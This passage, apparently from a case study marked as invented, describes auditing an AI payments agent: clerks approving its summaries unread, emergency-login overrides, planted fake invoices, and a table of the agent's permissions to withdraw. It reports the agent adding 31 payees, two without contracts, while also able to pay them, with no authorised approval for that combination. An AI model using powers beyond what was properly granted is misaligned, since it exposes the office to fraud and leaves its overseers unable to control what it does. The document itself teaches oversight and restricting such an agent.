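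The clerks review only ten invoices a day, so volume is not the cause. The auditor watches them work and finds that the screen shows the agent's summary, with the original invoice four clicks away. The repair is to put the invoice beside the summary and set aside a fixed time for reviews.

The treasurer reads the records of the 26 overrides and finds that four were real emergencies. Seventeen of the other 22 fell on the last two working days of a month, when one of the two clerks was busy closing the accounts. The office arranges a backup clerk for those days and limits the emergency login to four hours.

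The auditor then recommends what to withdraw.

| Permission (invented case) | Evidence | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Create payees | The agent added 31, and two have no contract on file | Withdraw today |
| Pay from the grants account | The backlog is gone, and the agent has made no payment since mid-October | Withdraw today |
| Four others unused for 60 days | Nobody can name a task that needs them | Withdraw today |
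| Pay invoices from $1,000 up to $5,000 | The auditor checked 600 and found no errors | Withdraw in ten working days unless the director and the treasurer approve it |
| Pay smaller invoices to listed suppliers | Approved in March, but the agent's decisions have since changed | Keep for ten working days while they review the changes |

The agent would have to lose its right to create payees even if all 31 suppliers had contracts, because it can also pay them and nobody with authority agreed to let it do both. Before November, new suppliers waited a week to be processed, so the clerks will now do this every morning.

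The case for the higher payment limit is stronger. After 600 payments without an error, the agent is probably no worse than the clerks. But only the manager approved the limit, and a good record does not replace the missing signatures of the director and the treasurer. If they refuse to sign, the clerks will review 25 invoices a day instead of ten, which takes 50 minutes at two minutes each.

The 41 changed decisions exceed the office's 3% threshold for requiring new approval, so a clerk marks which ones are improvements before the director and the treasurer decide whether to give it.

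The auditor plants another 20 fakes in the next quarter, and the clerks refuse 18. The range for the true refusal rate was 19% to 64% before the repairs and is now 68% to 99%. Since the two ranges do not overlap, the improvement is very unlikely to be luck. The auditor will write new fakes for the following quarter, because the clerks have been telling each other about the ones they caught.
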